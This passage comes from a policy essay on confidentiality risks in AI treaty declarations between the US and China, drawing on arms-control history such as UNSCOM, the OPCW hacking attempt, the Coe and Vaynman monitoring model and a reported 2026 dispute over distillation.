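To meet these objections, the draft let the host government decide how much visitors could see on a routine visit. The United States still rejected the protocol on 25 July 2001, which ended the negotiations. American officials said the text would put confidential business information at risk. They also said it would not catch cheats and could expose the country's defenses against biological weapons. The government had therefore accepted the drug companies' argument, but it might well have rejected the protocol without it.

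A competitor that learns about an AI developer's chips still has to buy its own, just as one that learns about a chemical plant still has to build a plant. But a competitor that gets a copy of the developer's code or finished models can use them directly, as it could a sample of a production strain. Developers could therefore reasonably accept chemical-style rules for an inventory of chips and still refuse to send code to anyone.

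They would also need a reason to cooperate, as the chemical makers had. IFP reports that the heads of several leading developers have said they would support managing the pace of AI. In White's letter to the committee, Anthropic noted that its chief executive had called for this in September, but declined to hand over the data. Access to chips might persuade developers to cooperate where general support for a slower pace does not. If the treaty let manufacturers sell advanced chips only to companies that their governments had declared, a developer would lose more by staying out of the declaration than by appearing in it.

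## What a rival government could learn from declared data

In a two-country commission, the rival government receives the declared data, so confidentiality rules can keep it only from the public and, if officials obey them, from competing companies. The rival's delegation would probably pass the data straight to its intelligence agencies for checking. Negotiators should therefore assume that anything they declare will reach the other side's spies and military planners.

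### Targets, timing and names

An attacker can use a list of data centers to choose targets. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Georgia Tech describes this as the first time a country deliberately attacked commercial data centers during a war. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon reported structural damage and said that a drone landing nearby had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reports that the attacks disrupted banking and payments.

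Iran found the data centers it struck without the help of treaty declarations. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, says it is highly likely that Iran targeted them deliberately. An Iranian news agency then published a list of "legitimate targets" that included the offices and infrastructure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

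A declaration would also reveal the number of chips at each address. Suppose six of the invented country's forty data centers hold 600,000 of its million H100-equivalents. A military planner with only satellite pictures might spread an attack over twenty large buildings, some of them full of ordinary web servers. A planner who also had the declaration would target those six data centers.

The Iranian strikes slightly weaken Baker and colleagues' argument that deterrence would limit this danger, since American military power did not protect an American company's buildings. But Iran was already under American and Israeli attack, and the buildings were outside the United States, so the strikes are poor evidence of how Washington and Beijing would treat each other's home territory.

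In peacetime, a rival would more likely use the list to infiltrate the sites. It could recruit a technician at one of the six, or get someone hired by the company that maintains the cooling systems.

If the declaration listed chips by type, it would also show which suppliers a country depended on. On 16 November 2026 Washington said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). If China declared how many Nvidia chips it had at each site, American officials could see how well the existing restrictions were working and which Chinese companies new restrictions would hurt most.

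A rival could use records of training runs to time a cyberattack. If Developer A registers a 90-day run that begins on 1 March, the finished model should be on its machines by the end of May, and a foreign hacker would want to be inside its network by then. Over several quarters, the rival could also use the records to see whether the country's AI development was speeding up.

The names in a declaration could also help a rival choose whom to hack. In *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, the U.S. Department of Justice alleges that a Russian military intelligence officer began studying the networks and staff of Westinghouse, the nuclear reactor company, in November 2014. Over the following months, the department says, he and others created a fake Westinghouse web domain and sent employees emails to capture their passwords. Intelligence services already know about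 OpenAI and DeepSeek, but a declaration might also name a little-known military contractor with 50,000 chips and the engineer who signs its reports.

Learning from declared data is different from stealing a model. A 400-billion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up 800 gigabytes. A list of a million chips with their serial numbers and addresses would take up perhaps 50 megabytes, and nobody could rebuild a model from it, so a government that had only the list would still have to break in to steal one.

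Baker and colleagues define confidentiality mainly as protecting models, data and code from theft. A system whose technical safeguards meet that standard could still give a rival the location of every large data center.

### Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff

Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this kind of exposure is the main reason states so seldom agree to limit their weapons. They reason that a state could always prove its compliance by letting inspectors go everywhere, so fear of cheating can't explain the rarity by itself. States refuse that access because the inspectors would also see things that would help the inspectors' own government in a war or an arms race.

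In their model, one state might secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out the discount they apply to future gains, the watched state will comply if:

[*s* + *d* × (1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *s* × *G* − *c*

Here *s* is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and *d* is the chance that the other side detects an effort that hasn't yet succeeded. *R* is the reward for complying, which the cheat loses once the other side finds out. *G* is the gain from succeeding and *c* is the cost of trying.

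Suppose *R* is 10, *G* is 40 and *c* is 1. If the secret effort has a 10 percent chance of success, monitoring needs to detect it at least 22 percent of the time. If the chance of success is 20 percent, the required detection rate rises to about 63 percent. Monitoring therefore has to be much better when cheating is quick, which is a problem for AI because the invented country could complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 29 days if it used all its chips. Coe and Vaynman add that cheating is harder to spot when a forbidden activity resembles a civilian one, as an illegal training run does.

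As monitoring improves, the watching state learns more that it could use in a conflict. Beyond some point, it would gain more by exploiting that information than by keeping the agreement, so the watched state refuses to allow that much monitoring. If deterring the watched state from cheating takes a 63 percent chance of detection, but the most monitoring it can safely allow gives only a 50 percent chance, the two states can't make a deal, even though both would be better off with one.

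Even a national total can reveal too much. In 1932 the British Admiralty warned that inspections might disclose stocks of war material that had "dwindled to a dangerously low level". Ministers feared that France would stop relying on Britain's promise to help defend it. A country with fewer AI chips than others assumed might hesitate to certify an accurate total for the same reason.

Governments can sometimes ease the conflict by asking for less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspecting any missile-related site in the Soviet Union at any time, then concluded that it couldn't accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed on the INF Treaty after narrowing the plan to a few procedures, including the monitoring outside one plant in each country.

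Coe and Vaynman's cases fit their theory well, though governments usually had other reasons to refuse as well, and the authors picked the cases. Applied to AI declarations, the theory gives roughly these results:

| Declaration | What a rival gains | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Certified national total | The country's overall strength and growth | Sites, companies and the timing of runs |
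| Company records | Targets, suppliers, leading companies and the timing of runs | Models, code and data, unless the treaty asks for them |
| Sealed records | The total and any entries the government opens | Unopened entries |

A national total is fairly safe to declare, but in a large country it can't show whether anyone broke a limit on single runs. Company records can provide much of that evidence, at a higher risk. Sealed records come closest to providing the evidence while protecting secrets, but each sample the commission opens reveals some of them. If it opens a random 40 of the same 200 site records every quarter, it will have read about 59 percent of them at least once after a year and 83 percent after two. Having a guarded computer check the records would slow this loss of secrecy, if both sides trusted the computer.

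A treaty could also require more detail about some sites than others. Coe and Vaynman point out that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but no monitoring of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for a bomb. An AI treaty could require site records for commercial data centers but only a total for military ones. The commission would have to watch for governments moving chips from commercial data centers to military ones, much as the Soviet Union moved tanks to its navy.

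### American intelligence and the inspectors in Iraq

The United Nations created a special commission, UNSCOM, after the 1991 Gulf War to verify the destruction of Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons. Time reported in 1999 that Iraq hid what it could and the inspectors turned to spying to find it. At UNSCOM's request, the United States installed equipment in Iraq to intercept the coded radio messages of Saddam Hussein's security services.

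The United States gave UNSCOM's leaders the intercepts that concerned weapons and kept the rest, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. Newspapers reported in January 1999 that information obtained this way had helped the United States choose targets for its air strikes on Iraq the previous month. Lippman and Goshko's *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (1999) reported that American officials acknowledged receiving intelligence from the inspectors but called it a byproduct of the inspectors' work. The officials denied working with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam and blamed Iraq for using the same security services to guard its weapons and its president.

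In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad headquarters. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes a Washington Post report that they hid antennas in the equipment to pick up messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. UNSCOM's leaders said they knew nothing about this, and the messages had nothing to do with its mission. The White House and the State Department declined to comment directly. Scott Ritter, a former inspector, also claimed that an inspection team with nine CIA officials was in Iraq during a coup attempt in June 1996, but CBS News noted that he reportedly did not offer proof of all his claims.

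These operations exposed the president's security arrangements and the army's communications. The information came from the inspectors' access and equipment, and apparently not from Iraq's written declarations. Sealing an AI declaration would therefore not remove the danger, because a commission that can't read the records has to rely more on meters and network devices inside the data centers. The host would need to be able to take those devices apart and read everything they sent out.

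Coe and Vaynman think the spying also helped cause the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing visits to palaces and security offices because it feared the inspectors would help the United States remove Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he was hiding weapons. An AI commission could make a similar mistake, because a government that bars inspectors from one data center may be hiding an illegal training run or protecting a computer that breaks foreign codes.

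Iraq was an extreme case, because the United Nations imposed the inspections on a defeated country and the United States was openly hostile to Iraq's government. Under a reciprocal treaty, each government would know that the other could retaliate in kind. But a bilateral commission could not follow the advice a UN panel gave in 1999, which was that UNSCOM should rely where possible on UN employees instead of experts lent by governments. The commission would have no neutral staff, so its inspectors would all work for the rival government.

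### Four Russians in The Hague

Governments outside a treaty, or members dissatisfied with what they receive, may try to steal the data. On 10 April 2018 four officers of the GRU, Russian military intelligence, arrived in the Netherlands on diplomatic passports. Three days later the Dutch stopped them as they tried to hack the OPCW's computer network, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russian cyber operation disrupted*. They had equipment in the trunk of a rental car next to the OPCW's headquarters and planned to get into the network through the building's Wi-Fi. OPCW (2018) said it had noticed more cyber activity since early that year. Russia dismissed the accusations as groundless, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Charged With OPCW Hacking Attempt*.

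The Dutch defense minister said the men did not get into the OPCW's systems, according to a report carried by Lincoln Daily News. Data on the equipment they abandoned linked it to a hotel in Lausanne, where the GRU had allegedly hacked an anti-doping official's laptop, and to another hotel in Kuala Lumpur. The officers had planned to go next to a Swiss laboratory that was analyzing the nerve agent used against a former GRU officer in Britain, so they were probably more interested in that investigation than in the chemical declarations.

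In a US–Chinese commission, each government would hold a copy of the other's declaration. Russia or some other country might hack whichever government had weaker security, so both countries' data would be only as safe as that government's systems. A third country would gain more from such a theft if the declarations were more detailed.

A thief could also alter a stolen AI declaration and publish it to make a government look like it was cheating. The American indictment alleges that Russian officers stole athletes' medical information and published it, sometimes after altering the documents. The parties could identify a forgery by comparing it with their own copies, but they might have to publish part of the real declaration to convince anyone else.

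### The distillation dispute of 2026

Washington and Beijing already accuse each other of bad faith over AI. On 8 September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of copying abilities from American models by distillation, which means putting many questions to a strong model and training another model on its answers. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It also alleges that they used shared subscriptions, and resellers that disguised where requests came from.

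China's foreign ministry told the United States to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique, also used by American companies, and promised countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to AsiaOne.

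The episode is weak evidence about the risks of declaring data under a treaty. The companies allegedly gained unauthorized access to the models and trained on their answers, and a count of OpenAI's chips would not have helped them do that. The accusation is more relevant to whether American officials would trust Beijing to keep data confidential. If they believe Beijing knew about the copying and let it continue, they will doubt that it would keep an American developer's training records from Chinese companies.

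Distillation also makes a training record harder to interpret. The American agencies call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of the copied data. The FLOP figure for a run similarly omits the computation that someone else's chips did to produce the copied answers. A rival government that judged a model by the size of its training run could therefore underestimate it, though by how much is unclear. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up as far as they had, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside better engineering and algorithms.

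### What rivals know already

The advisory supports one of the best arguments for disclosure, which is that intelligence services already know much of what a declaration would contain. For each company it describes in detail, the advisory lists the American models copied, the approximate dates and the skills extracted. But it also says DeepSeek was copying Claude Sonnet 4.5 by mid-2025, which is wrong because Anthropic didn't release that model until September. Journalists can find out a lot too. Reuters pieced together China's use of distillation from more than 300 documents, including academic papers, patents and job advertisements.

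A declaration would still help intelligence agencies, because they don't know which of their guesses are right. Suppose a rival's agency has found 34 of the invented country's 40 data centers and suspects ten other buildings. The declaration would reveal the other six and let the agency stop watching buildings that had no AI chips. The agency could also use it to judge which of its informants to believe.

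Checking the declaration would also expose the rival's own secrets. If American officials asked about an undeclared data center, Beijing would learn that they had found it and might work out how. Coe and Vaynman note that revealing evidence of cheating can make later cheating harder to detect. A government that discovered a violation might therefore keep quiet about it, at least for a while.

Disclosure can also make both sides feel safer. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) observe in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that rivals sometimes cooperate to reduce uncertainty and the risk of unintended escalation. Their example is the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory. The country being observed may inspect the aircraft first to confirm that it carries only the agreed sensors, or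 provide its own aircraft for the flight.

Suppose a rival thinks the invented country has between 700,000 and 1,600,000 H100-equivalents and plans to match the higher figure. A believable declaration of 1,000,000 could let the rival buy 600,000 fewer. In the late 1950s, many American politicians similarly believed the Soviet Union was racing ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence had concluded from satellite photographs that the Soviets had no more than about 25. An honest Soviet declaration would have calmed American fears much earlier, but it would also have revealed how weak the Soviet missile force was.

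Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out this benefit because they assume that a state would already have published any information that helped it, even without a treaty. That assumption is too strong for AI. A government can announce a modest number of chips whenever it likes, but its rival has little reason to believe the number unless it can check it.

### The leader or the follower?

Bucknall and colleagues warn that a leading country may refuse to cooperate on joint safety research if its rival would gain more. The same concern applies to declarations, where who gains depends on what the two governments exchange.

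If the United States and China exchanged lists of data centers and chips, the United States would probably learn more, even though it leads. Outsiders already know a great deal about American sites and much less about Chinese ones. The United States could also use its control over chip exports to act on what it learned. Similarly, during the Cold War, American officials believed that their country's openness put them at a disadvantage, so they tended to favor inspections, which the Soviet Union resisted.

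Training records would be more useful to the country that is behind, since they would show how much computing a better model had needed and when the next one was coming. But if Chinese developers, who have had to work with fewer advanced chips, have learned to train good models with less computing, American companies would want to know how much less. Code would help whichever side had the worse methods. China would probably gain more than the United States from a full exchange.

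Exchanging national totals would look more even, but the two governments could react to them very differently. If the American total turned out to be five times the Chinese one, Beijing might speed up its chip production, and Washington might decide it had little need for a treaty.

In 1951 the CIA tried to work out which superpower would gain more military advantage from what inspectors learned incidentally, and recommended limiting inspections to protect American secrets. American and Chinese negotiators would each need to make the same comparison for every item in a proposed declaration. They might find it fair for the United States to give more detail about its training runs in return for China giving more detail about its data centers.
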